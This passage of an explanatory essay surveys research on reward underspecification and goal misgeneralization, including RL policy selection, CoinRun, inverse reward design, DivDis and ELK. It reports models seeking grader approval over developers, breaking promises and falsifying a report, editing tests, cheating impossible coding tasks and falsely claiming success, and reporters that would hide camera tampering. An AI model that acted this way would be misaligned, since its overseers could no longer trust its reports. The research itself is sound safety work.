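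The experiment shows that a reward can be correct on every example and still train a capable model to stop using its ability. It doesn't show how often such failures occur in practice, because no competent developer would put every correct answer in the same place. The training may also have made the shortcut unusually easy to learn, since its first stage rewarded models for answering with a single letter and no reasoning.

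### Reinforcement learning as selection

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) explains how training could produce this kind of failure without changing any of the model's skills. If a model behaves like a mixture of several policies, reinforcement learning may only change how often it uses each one.

They built such a mixture from a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, and a set of easy science questions. Each question was labelled A or B regardless of its content. The researchers first trained the model to imitate two policies equally often. One, called Alice, answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while the other, called Bob, did the opposite. Each response began with the name of its policy, so they could see which one the model was using.

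They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 on questions labelled A and fell from 0.40 to 0 on the same questions labelled B. Training on label B instead had the reverse effect.

The selection argument treats the policies as fixed and lets only their weights change. Policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i on the training questions, so the model's average reward is J = sum of w_i × r_i. The weights come from adjustable scores η_i, with w_i proportional to e^(η_i). Following the gradient of J changes each score at the rate

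w_i × (r_i − J).

Suppose Alice correctly answers 60% of the questions labelled A, and Bob, who always refuses them, earns 0. With equal weights, J is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.15, and Bob's falls at the same rate. The weight keeps shifting to Alice until she has nearly all of it and J is close to 0.6. Performance on label B does not enter the calculation, so nothing in this process prevents it from getting worse.

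These invented numbers match a preliminary run in which the researchers sampled the model's responses at random, and accuracy on label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. The main experiment didn't show this doubling because it always used the model's most probable response, which magnifies small imbalances in the initial mixture.

Barzdukas and colleagues also proved that when several policies share the highest reward, the formula raises the score of the one with the most weight fastest, so its lead over the others grows. If the training data cannot distinguish two policies, reinforcement learning therefore favours the one that the model already used more often.

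Developers might hope to prevent failures on new tasks by regularly retraining a model on recent tasks. In a further experiment, the researchers labelled questions with years and built a mixture of three policies. Each policy answered questions labelled up to a cutoff year and refused all later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the initial training data.

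| Stage of training | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the three policies | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| Further reinforcement learning on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0% |

On questions labelled 2025, the policy that stops after 2025 and the one that stops after 2026 earn the same reward. The first started with three times as much data as the second and came to dominate, as the result about equal rewards would suggest. Each round of retraining improved the model on the year it covered, but none improved it on 2027.

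The design of the experiments made the failures unavoidable, because no policy in the first answered questions under both labels and no policy in the second answered questions from 2027. If the first mixture had also contained a policy, Carol, that answered under both labels, Carol would have earned as much reward on label A as Alice, and their initial weights would have determined which of them came to dominate. The experiments don't address the important question for a real model, which is how much weight such general policies have before reinforcement learning begins.

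The basic pattern held under several changes to the design. It appeared in a model with 27 billion parameters, with two different sets of questions instead of two labels, and with English or Chinese reasoning instead of the names. In a mixture of twenty policies that each answered questions under three of six labels, training on three labels selected the one policy that answered all three. Accuracy rose to about 60% on those labels and fell to 0 on the others. The researchers found it hard to make several of these features more natural at once, and they present the models as proof that such failures are possible.

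### Pursuing the grader's approval

Designers can separate the goal of reaching a coin from the goal of reaching a wall by moving the coin. It is much harder to separate the intended goal from the goal of satisfying the grader, the process that scores a system's outputs. If the grader rewards what the designers intend, both goals lead to the same behaviour. More varied training doesn't help, because every training situation has a grader, and a system that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will always score well.

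In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to measure the difference. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In an example from their OpenAI post *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and returned 4.

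Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement because a capable model may recognise a statement about the grader in its prompt as a test and choose the answer it expects the evaluators to approve of. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of generated documents, including news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated an invented fact about the grader as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

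Teaching the model one fact was not enough. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore taught each model that the grader and another authority wanted opposite things, and they taught a second copy the reverse. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

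Here G is the grader and D is the other authority, such as the developer. The feature f might be a list comprehension, a compact way of building a list in Python, and not-f an ordinary loop. R is the proportion of outputs with feature f from the copy that learned the preferences in brackets. Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about zero.

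When averaging over several features, the researchers converted each proportion R to log-odds, log(R / (1 − R)), because a feature that is already very rare or very common has little room to change. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 48% to 52% are both 4 percentage points, but the first is an increase of 1.65 in log-odds and the second is an increase of 0.16.

### More reward-seeking later in training

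The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a reinforcement learning run in the development of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They used three coding-style choices with no right answer and compared four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required training 36 separate copies of each checkpoint.

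The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority opposed the grader. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase was clear in short Python tasks and a task about broken promises, but uncertain in two others, one of which used realistic programming exercises.

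In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a tool it needs to complete its work. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
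|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern. The documents also made both copies of the early checkpoint break their promises much less often than the original had, probably because so much text about honesty made the subject more prominent. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

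### How far to trust the measurement

The researchers checked their method on models whose tendencies they already knew something about. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks that they could pass by editing the tests, and both had learned to do so. In short Python tasks, the mean gap in the grader's favour for list comprehensions rose from 33 points for the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to 86 points for the version trained to exploit rewards. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, it rose only from 2 to 15 points. This fits Redwood's impression that Kimi had absorbed the training less deeply.

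The researchers also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but in three of four evaluations the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had moved towards users. If they are right, the test tracks changes in a model, but the sign of a single gap doesn't reliably show what the model was trained to do.

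The evidence for the trend comes from one training run of one model family, and mostly from short programming tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method extensively before the test worked reliably, so a gap near zero in a new model might only mean that the documents didn't change its behaviour. More capable models might also detect that someone had altered their beliefs. The test compares only the authorities on its list, so it could miss another influence that affects the model's behaviour more than the grader does.

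The results also don't establish what causes reward-seeking. Redwood's models learned from a misspecified reward, since editing the tests earned full reward, and some of o3's training rewards may have been exploitable too. Reward-seeking can in principle develop under a correct reward, because it would earn just as much as the intended behaviour, but these experiments don't isolate that case.

### Is "goal" more than a name for a correlated feature?

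Machine learning researchers could already describe many of these failures more simply, by saying that the system relied on a feature that happened to accompany success in training. A sceptic can say that the CoinRun agent associated moving right with reward, and that calling this a goal adds nothing to the explanation.

Some of the evidence supports the sceptic. Shah and colleagues themselves count an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in the background as a case of goal misgeneralization, with "detect snow" as its goal. By that standard, almost any misleading correlation a model learns would also count as goal misgeneralization.

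Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, an apparent preference for colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports on more than 1,000 agents trained in a simplified version of the maze. These agents had learned to detect the object through one particular colour channel of the image, and retraining with a different random seed could change which object they preferred.

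The description in terms of features also suffices for a recent experiment with language models that can search the web or run code. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and on factual questions, which usually required a search. They added an irrelevant tag resembling a web index entry to the factual questions. When they later put the tag on grade-school mathematics problems, the model searched the web 40.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% without the tag.

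Nothing suggests that this model was pursuing searches as a goal. The case also falls outside Langosco and colleagues' definition, which requires a low reward in the new situation. The model's accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so the useless searches lowered its accuracy only slightly.

Even so, skill seems to matter for such shortcuts. Tags associated with code had no comparable effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematics problems in training, where the model made little progress. Tags associated with search had no effect there either. This fits Langosco and colleagues' view that a system must acquire robust skills before it can misgeneralize a goal, although Yang and colleagues compared only two tools.

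The sceptic's view overlooks that knowing a system's goal can let us predict more than knowing which feature it responds to. A feature explains what triggers a response, while a goal also lets us predict that the system will reach the same result from new starting points and around new obstacles, and helps us predict how bad the outcome will be. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent kept following it and scored far worse than a random policy, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. When they instead left the agent unable to use its skills by turning its images upside down, it got stuck and did less damage.

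The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans using a learned reward model and a learned model of how the world responds to its actions. Better predictions will help if the agent's plans fail because it predicts the world badly, but they will make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal if its reward model is biased. A developer who knew only that the agent relied on a bad feature could not tell whether better predictions would help or do harm.

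Reward-seeking is the hardest case for the sceptic to explain. Both copies of a model received the same coding prompts, but they wrote in opposite styles because they had learned opposite facts about the grader, so no feature of the prompt explains the difference. The sceptic would have to say that the relevant feature is whatever the model believes the grader rewards. But a system that changes its methods to suit such a belief is close to what people ordinarily mean by a system with a goal.

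Some evidence also comes from inside models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of a grader in its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. But the effect may be shallow. Anthropic describes the changes as mostly matters of style and presentation, in a passage that a reader quoted in the forum discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

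The word "goal" therefore helps little in explaining a model that always chooses A, more in explaining an agent that follows its partner into penalties, and most in explaining a model that changes its style to suit its grader. Even where the word helps, a system may have more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn et al., 2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and suggested that subtle features of the environment determine which one they pursue. To predict what such an agent will do, a developer would need to know its goals and the features that make it switch between them.

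## Underspecification as a robustness problem

Many of these failures look like ordinary breakdowns in unfamiliar conditions. The CoinRun agent did well until researchers moved the coin, and reward models that agreed on held-out comparisons disagreed about unusual responses. This suggests treating underspecification as a problem of robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change. On this view, the reward is right on the training inputs and failures appear only when the inputs change, so developers should build systems whose behaviour holds up under change.

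Both premises are true of CoinRun and of the cleaning robot with dirt sensors in the floor. The conclusion is less certain because it doesn't specify what has to be robust.

### Robust in which respect?

When the coin moves, the agent that runs right does exactly what it did in training, while an agent that pursues the coin changes its route. If robustness means that changes in the environment don't affect behavior, the first agent is more robust. We prefer the second only because we already know that the coin should determine the route and the wall should not. If the image contrast changes instead, we want the route to stay the same. Someone has to decide for each feature whether the agent should respond when it changes, and the training levels contain no evidence about this.

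A system has capability robustness if it keeps its skills in new situations, and objective robustness if it keeps using them for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) traces a similar distinction to Paul Christiano, who in 2018 called a failure benign if the agent stops acting capably and malign if it capably pursues something unintended.

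Improving only the first kind of robustness can do harm. The agent that followed its misleading partner did more damage with its skills intact than without them. New skills can also create new ambiguity. For an assistant that lies badly, the goals of telling the truth and never getting caught in a lie require the same behaviour. Once it can lie well, the two goals no longer require the same behaviour, and it could pursue either one robustly.

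### Searching for situations that separate two goals

Training can produce objective robustness if it includes situations where the intended goal and its substitute require different actions. Langosco and colleagues created such situations manually by moving the coin in some training levels, but they knew the substitute in advance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a way to find such situations without that knowledge.

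The paper's example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so if it stops within 0.02 of the best average return, it may produce this mouse. The paper proves in general that a policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can count as nearly optimal if the share of mazes that distinguish that goal from the intended one is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates.

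The alternative is to minimise the maximum regret. Regret is the difference between what a policy earns in a maze and what the best policy for that maze would earn. An adversary chooses mazes that maximise the mouse's regret, and the mouse trains on those. Against the corner-running mouse, it chooses only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so the loss can rise from 0.01 to nearly 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a policy within 0.02 of the best solution to this problem is also within 0.02 of the best return on any mix of the available mazes, provided it can observe the whole maze. The adversary has to maximise regret because, if it minimised return instead, it might choose mazes in which even a perfect mouse earns little.

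In grid-world experiments, existing methods that approximate this objective resisted goal misgeneralization better than training on randomly drawn mazes did. They still failed in some cases because they did not always find the policy that the theorem describes.

The theorem also depends on Abdel Sadek and colleagues' stated assumption that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing mazes. Suppose instead that the cleaning robot trains on the learned weights 0 and 1, which reward only a clean picture. At the earlier costs of 0.3 for cleaning and 0.05 for covering the camera, cleaning earns 0.7 and covering earns 0.95. A robot that cleans therefore has a regret of 0.25, and the adversary will keep presenting dirty rooms until the robot learns to cover its camera.

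The robustness remedy works when the reward is correct everywhere but the policy learned the wrong goal from it. If the reward is learned and correct only on familiar inputs, searching harder for difficult situations will reinforce the reward's errors. The methods below address this by keeping several candidate rewards.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* turns the advice to read a designer's reward as evidence into a calculation. It assumes that she probably wrote a reward that leads to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If v is the reward she wrote and w is a candidate for the one she intended, then

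P(v given w) is proportional to exp(β × the average reward, according to w, of the behaviour that v produces in training).

The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Multiplying this probability by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the probability that she intended w.

Suppose her training map contains dirt and grass but no lava. She can write a reward that sends the robot around the grass or one that sends it across two squares of it. Her intended weight on grass is either −1 or +1 per square, with equal prior probability, and β is 1. If the weight is −1, going around is worth 0 to her and crossing is worth −2, so she writes the grass-avoiding reward with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. If the weight is +1, she writes it with probability 12%. After receiving the grass-avoiding reward, the robot therefore assigns 88% probability to a weight of −1.

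Neither behaviour touches lava on this map, so the calculation doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, even if she gave lava a weight of 0.

The robot then has to choose a route despite this uncertainty. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and each step has a reward of −1. A direct route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, while a detour around the lava takes eight. The direct route's total reward is −4 on average and the detour's is −8, so a robot that maximises the average drives through the lava. In the worst case the direct route's total is −14 and the detour's is still −8, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour.

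The researchers tested such a planner on small grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each terrain, it reliably avoided lava, which a robot following the written reward literally could enter. In another version, two sensors agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava, which one classified as grass and the other as the target. The robot went to the target that both sensors recognised. In a harder version, the robot had no lava indicator, only 50 numbers describing each square. It still tended to avoid lava when the designer's reward had been fitted to those numbers.

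### Concepts that split

Inverse reward design represents uncertainty about the weights of features the robot already has. Stuart Armstrong's work concerns concepts that divide as a system learns more. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls it "model splintering" when the concepts behind a goal break down. Concept extrapolation means extending the goal beyond that point. Sometimes a concept has one natural successor, as when physicists carried the concept of energy into relativity. The everyday idea of temperature has at least two, a physical quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold.

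Armstrong's main example is an AI trained on videos of happy people. The intended reward (R1) is "make humans happy", but "make videos of happy humans" (R2) fits the same data. In the interview he accepts that R2 will always fit best, because the data consist of videos. He says he has not proved it, but he expects R1 to be a close competitor because the videos are much easier to match to happy humans than to stock prices or the moons of Jupiter.

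An AI that has generated both candidate rewards can ask people which they meant. It can also act cautiously by maximising a mixture such as log(R1) + log(R2), as Armstrong suggests. Suppose the AI has 100 units of effort, and each unit makes one person happy or produces ten videos. Maximising R1 + R2 puts all the effort into videos, for a total of 1,000. Maximising the logarithmic mixture avoids this, because the logarithm of zero happy people is minus infinity. Instead, it divides the effort equally, giving 50 happy people and 500 videos. The division would be the same if each unit of effort produced a hundred times as many videos.

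In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the approach on the game with the displaced coin. After the usual training, their agent explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward. Their algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end. One version of the agent maximised the average of the two. For another, a person would compare two images and pick the one that showed success. The researchers scored the agents on 50,000 new levels.

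| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Average of the two candidate rewards | 65.42% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.70% |

The first row shows how often an agent gets the coin just because it is on the agent's path. One human choice raised the gain over that baseline from about 4 percentage points to 16. No agent in the comparison was trained on the true reward in such levels, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 28% is due to a wrong goal and how much to a lack of skill. The algorithm also belongs to Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, and the paper doesn't explain how it arrived at these two candidates.

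### Two classifiers from one dataset

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published their method in full, though for classifiers rather than rewards. Suppose the labelled pictures show only cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could succeed by recognising either the animal or the background. The method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more output heads, each of which has to label these pictures correctly. It also uses unlabelled pictures from the new conditions, which include cows on sand and camels on grass. The training penalty is

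errors on labelled pictures + λ1 × mutual information between heads + λ2 × imbalance.

Mutual information measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. If the four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree half the time, and their mutual information is zero. Two animal heads always agree, so their mutual information is 1 bit. Rewarding disagreement instead would not work, because a head that reversed the animal head's answers would disagree every time while relying on the same feature. Its mutual information with the animal head is also 1 bit. The last term discourages a head from giving nearly all the new pictures the same label.

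In the second stage, people label a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most, and the method keeps the more accurate head. Lee and colleagues usually used two heads and 16 labels.

"Diversify and Disambiguate" evaluates DivDis after training on photographs in which waterbirds always appeared over water and landbirds over land. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better network from an ordinary pair gave only 36.0%, so the gain depended on making DivDis's heads differ. On tumour images from a hospital absent from the labelled data, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the next best method.

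DivDis had weaker results on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It got 55.0% on the worst group. Another method got 81.1% when the researchers could tune it with labels for every group, but 40.6% without those labels.

### Candidate rewards in language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of inverse reward design or concept extrapolation on language models in 2025 or 2026. The closest experiments use related methods.

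In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model many scoring heads (100 in the 2-billion-parameter version). They trained all the heads on the same preferences, with built-in random differences to keep the heads from becoming identical. For a new user or type of task, their method, HyRe, tests the heads on a few labelled comparisons and weights each in proportion to e^(−errors), where "errors" is the number of comparisons it gets wrong. A head with no errors therefore gets about seven times the weight of a head with two. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

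| Scoring method | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| All heads weighted equally | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe with 1 label per task type | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe with 5 labels | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe with 10 labels | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, found using the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains over the original models are small, at most 1.3 points. But the last row shows that the heads included a considerably better reward than the one found with ten labels.

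*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the inference in inverse reward design. The researchers took pairs of texts, one from an ordinary language model and one from a version trained to be less toxic, and inferred a probability distribution over the rewards that could explain the difference. They used models with up to 8 billion parameters and introduced the comparisons in five rounds. A model trained on the average reward after the first round learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Training on rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward, without degrading the text in this way.

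In this case, more data of the same kind was enough. Bou and colleagues also report that the distribution kept narrowing, and they interpret this as falling ambiguity. The narrowing is weak evidence for that, because their approximation treats the weights as independent. Suppose the cleaning robot's weights each start with a standard deviation of 1, and people compare clean and dirty rooms through a clear camera 1,000 times, choosing the clean one 73% of the time. The comparisons do not constrain w1 − w2, so each weight should keep a standard deviation of about 0.7. The independent approximation gives about 0.07, which keeps falling as comparisons accumulate. A method that uses this approximation can therefore become confident about the covered camera without any data on it.

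### When the right reward is not among the candidates

All these methods fail if no candidate resembles the intended reward. The method in *Inverse Reward Design* did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target before the inference began. According to the paper, if the robot received only the colour values of each square, a weighted sum of those values probably could not express what the designer wanted.

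Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) measured how often the problem arises for Diversify and Disambiguate (DivDis) in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They assumed that the best candidate is always chosen, so any failure meant that no good candidate existed. DivDis worked best when the misleading feature matched the correct label in half of the unlabelled examples. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points for DivDis and a similar method when the proportion differed from each method's best. Replacing the best type of network with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points.

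Adding more candidates did not help DivDis, which scored 49.4% on the bird photographs with two heads and 48.4% with five when using the second-best network. Benoit and colleagues also proved that variety alone does not guarantee a good classifier. If four new pictures all have the correct label A, seven classifiers could label them AABB, ABAB, ABBA, BBBB, BBAA, BABA and BAAB. No two agree on more than two pictures, yet none labels more than two correctly. In practice the methods do better because networks tend to learn features that people also find natural, so the methods depend on the same inductive bias that caused the original problem.

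Armstrong reached a related conclusion from images of two handwritten digits, one above the other. People see two features, but every curve of each digit could also count as a feature. In the AXRP interview, he explains that the unlabelled images determine which features the method separates. The CoinRun agent likewise needed examples of coins away from the wall before it could separate the two goals. Both methods are therefore useful for a change that developers can sample in advance, but much less useful for one that nobody has encountered.

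HyRe has the same limit. Reweighting its heads did no better than weighting them equally on four datasets where the type of input changed, such as wildlife cameras in new locations. In a test of harmlessness, the original reward model was 52.2% accurate and reweighting raised this to 57.7%, while a model fine-tuned on harmlessness data reached 73.3%. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method suits disagreements about preferences better than changes in the inputs.

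### The price of caution

A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar. *Inverse Reward Design* gives the example of a giant pot of gold, which the robot would avoid for the same reason it would avoid lava. Planning this way would seriously restrict a language model, since almost every conversation contains something new.

The amount of caution also depends on the baseline against which the worst case is measured. A baseline is needed because adding a constant to a reward changes its worst value without changing any preference. If the robot's starting position is assigned zero reward under every candidate, the robot tends to stay where it is when uncertain. The researchers got better results by assigning zero to the average behaviour in training, but they expected the best choice to vary with the situation.

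Armstrong's logarithmic mixture has this weakness too. Adding 100 to R1 doesn't change how it compares outcomes, but the AI with 100 units of effort now maximises log(R1 + 100) + log(R2), which it does by putting all its effort into videos. The mixture is meant to be cautious, yet it leads the AI to put no effort into R1, even though R1 is still among the candidates. Even with a sensible zero point for each reward, ten candidates that each need separate effort would leave the intended one with a tenth of the total.

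In CoinRun, the agent that averaged the two rewards got the coin 6 percentage points less often than the agent given the correct reward, partly because it also kept trying to reach the end of the level. DivDis avoids this loss by using only one head, but it has no protection if that head is the wrong one.

### Choosing between candidates

Choosing between candidates requires information from outside the training data, but sometimes only a little. A single label for a photograph of a cow in the desert is enough to choose between a head that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no answer can halve a list of candidates, so ten well-chosen questions could narrow about a thousand candidates to one. On the waterbird photographs, DivDis with four labels beat two fine-tuning methods that used 128.

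People don't always have to label new cases to resolve the ambiguity. Lee and colleagues trained two heads on images that paired a handwritten digit with a vehicle. Maps of the pixels each head relied on in a training image showed that one used the digit and the other the vehicle. A person could choose between the heads from these maps, but still had to know that the vehicle mattered.

Some concepts can be made more precise in several ways, with no single correct choice. For example, "temperature" could mean the physical quantity or the feeling, and which one a person chooses may depend on what they want to use the word for. Goals such as human flourishing may also divide into several meanings. If so, training on a few labels would fix one meaning before people had decided which they wanted.

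Even when there is a correct answer, people have to be able to recognise it. The person who chose between the two CoinRun rewards could see the coin, but someone choosing between R1 and R2 from only a video of smiling people can't tell whether those people exist.

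## Underspecification as an oversight problem

The cleaning robot's weights were unknown because nobody had labelled a covered camera, and one correct label was enough to set w2 to 0. This suggests that underspecification is a shortage of labels. If so, designers should improve oversight, the process by which people check a system's work and correct it.

The argument assumes that someone will find the cases that distinguish the intended reward from other rewards that also fit the training data, that people will label those cases correctly, and that the labels will arrive before the system does serious harm.

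### Getting the labels in time

In active querying, the system chooses which cases to ask people about, usually ones where its candidate rewards disagree. If the camera is covered in one situation out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 situations has about a 10% chance of including a covered camera. A robot that keeps the weight pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1) as candidates can instead search its unlabelled images for one where they give different scores, and ask about that image. Developers can do this before deployment, so waiting for an answer does no harm. But if every candidate gives the covered camera a score of 1, a search for disagreement will not select it.

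In continued training after deployment, people label a sample of what the system does and developers retrain it on the results, so no one has to find the cases in advance. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider this a promising way to maintain performance when conditions change. The robot will eventually meet a covered camera, and someone will label what it does. By then it may have left several rooms dirty, so the method depends on mistakes doing little harm. The method may also correct only the problems that have already come up, as when retraining a model on each new year's questions left it failing on the next year's.

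Paul Christiano made cheap mistakes an explicit assumption in the post *low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if no handful of decisions matters much on its own. Only average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect data and retrain. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before developers can train on the latest data, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what its designers intend, within a constant multiple of

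ρ × k × √T.

If the constant is 1, each decision can lose at most 1, and retraining lags by 10 decisions, then the total loss over 10,000 decisions is at most 1,000, an average of 0.1 per decision. Over a million decisions it is at most 10,000, an average of 0.01 per decision. The bound is useless if a single decision can destroy everything of value.

Christiano argues that retraining can meet this goal. He defines the loss from a decision as the value it loses even if the system behaves as intended from then on, and the total loss is the sum over all decisions. For convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a poor local solution, the usual training algorithm keeps this sum within a multiple of √T. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so Christiano offers only a heuristic argument for that case.

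The argument also assumes that developers can calculate how bad each decision really is. Christiano chose the low-stakes case to isolate the difficulty of this calculation.

| Method | Must someone find the deciding cases in advance? | Must people label correctly? | Do labels arrive before serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active querying before deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if deployment waits for them |
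| Continued training | No | Yes | Only if early mistakes are cheap |
| Continued training with low stakes | No | Yes | Yes, by assumption |

Low-stakes situations can still be unsafe. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, AI systems could do great damage if people did not understand the individual steps.

A later commenter on the post argues that existing techniques can already solve the low-stakes problem. Some recent evidence suggests otherwise. According to Bowkis and colleagues, when developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can at least recognise these failures when they check.

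### When evaluators cannot tell

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine cases in which people would give the wrong label. They imagine an AI that controls the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. A model predicts what a camera will show, given its current view and a planned sequence of actions. The system carries out plans whose predicted videos look good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera.

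The prediction model must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not predict the picture correctly. The researchers therefore consider training an extra part of the network, called a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply reliable answers only in simple situations, for example when a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious.

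Two different reporters fit those answers equally well. A direct translator reports what the prediction model has inferred about the diamond, in terms people can understand. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the video and the plan. They give the same answers wherever people judge correctly. If a sophisticated plan fools people, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. The simulator's behaviour is close to reward-seeking, since it gives the answer its grader would accept.

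Moving the coin in CoinRun resolved the ambiguity because anyone could see where the coin was. In the vault, the two reporters differ only where people are wrong, so labels from those people would favour the simulator. Even one wrong label in the original training data has this effect, because the simulator reproduces the mistake and the translator doesn't.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get better labels. In one, a human operator secretly exploits a flaw in the camera's software and then labels the result. Suppose the software has 100 flaws and the operator exploits flaw 9. An observer who had thought only of other flaws would be fooled, so the label rules out a reporter that simulates that observer. It doesn't rule out a reporter that simulates a more careful person who checks all 100. In another, AI assistants teach people about flaws they had never considered. A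 reporter could then simulate the best-informed person with an assistant, and it would still miss tampering that exploits physics unknown to both.

Another idea is to reward the reporter for particular patterns in its answers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the prediction model's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to choose among answers a person would find plausible.

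These are worst-case arguments, in which one plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal. They don't show that training would usually produce the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the prediction model has already inferred the facts.

### The weather reporter

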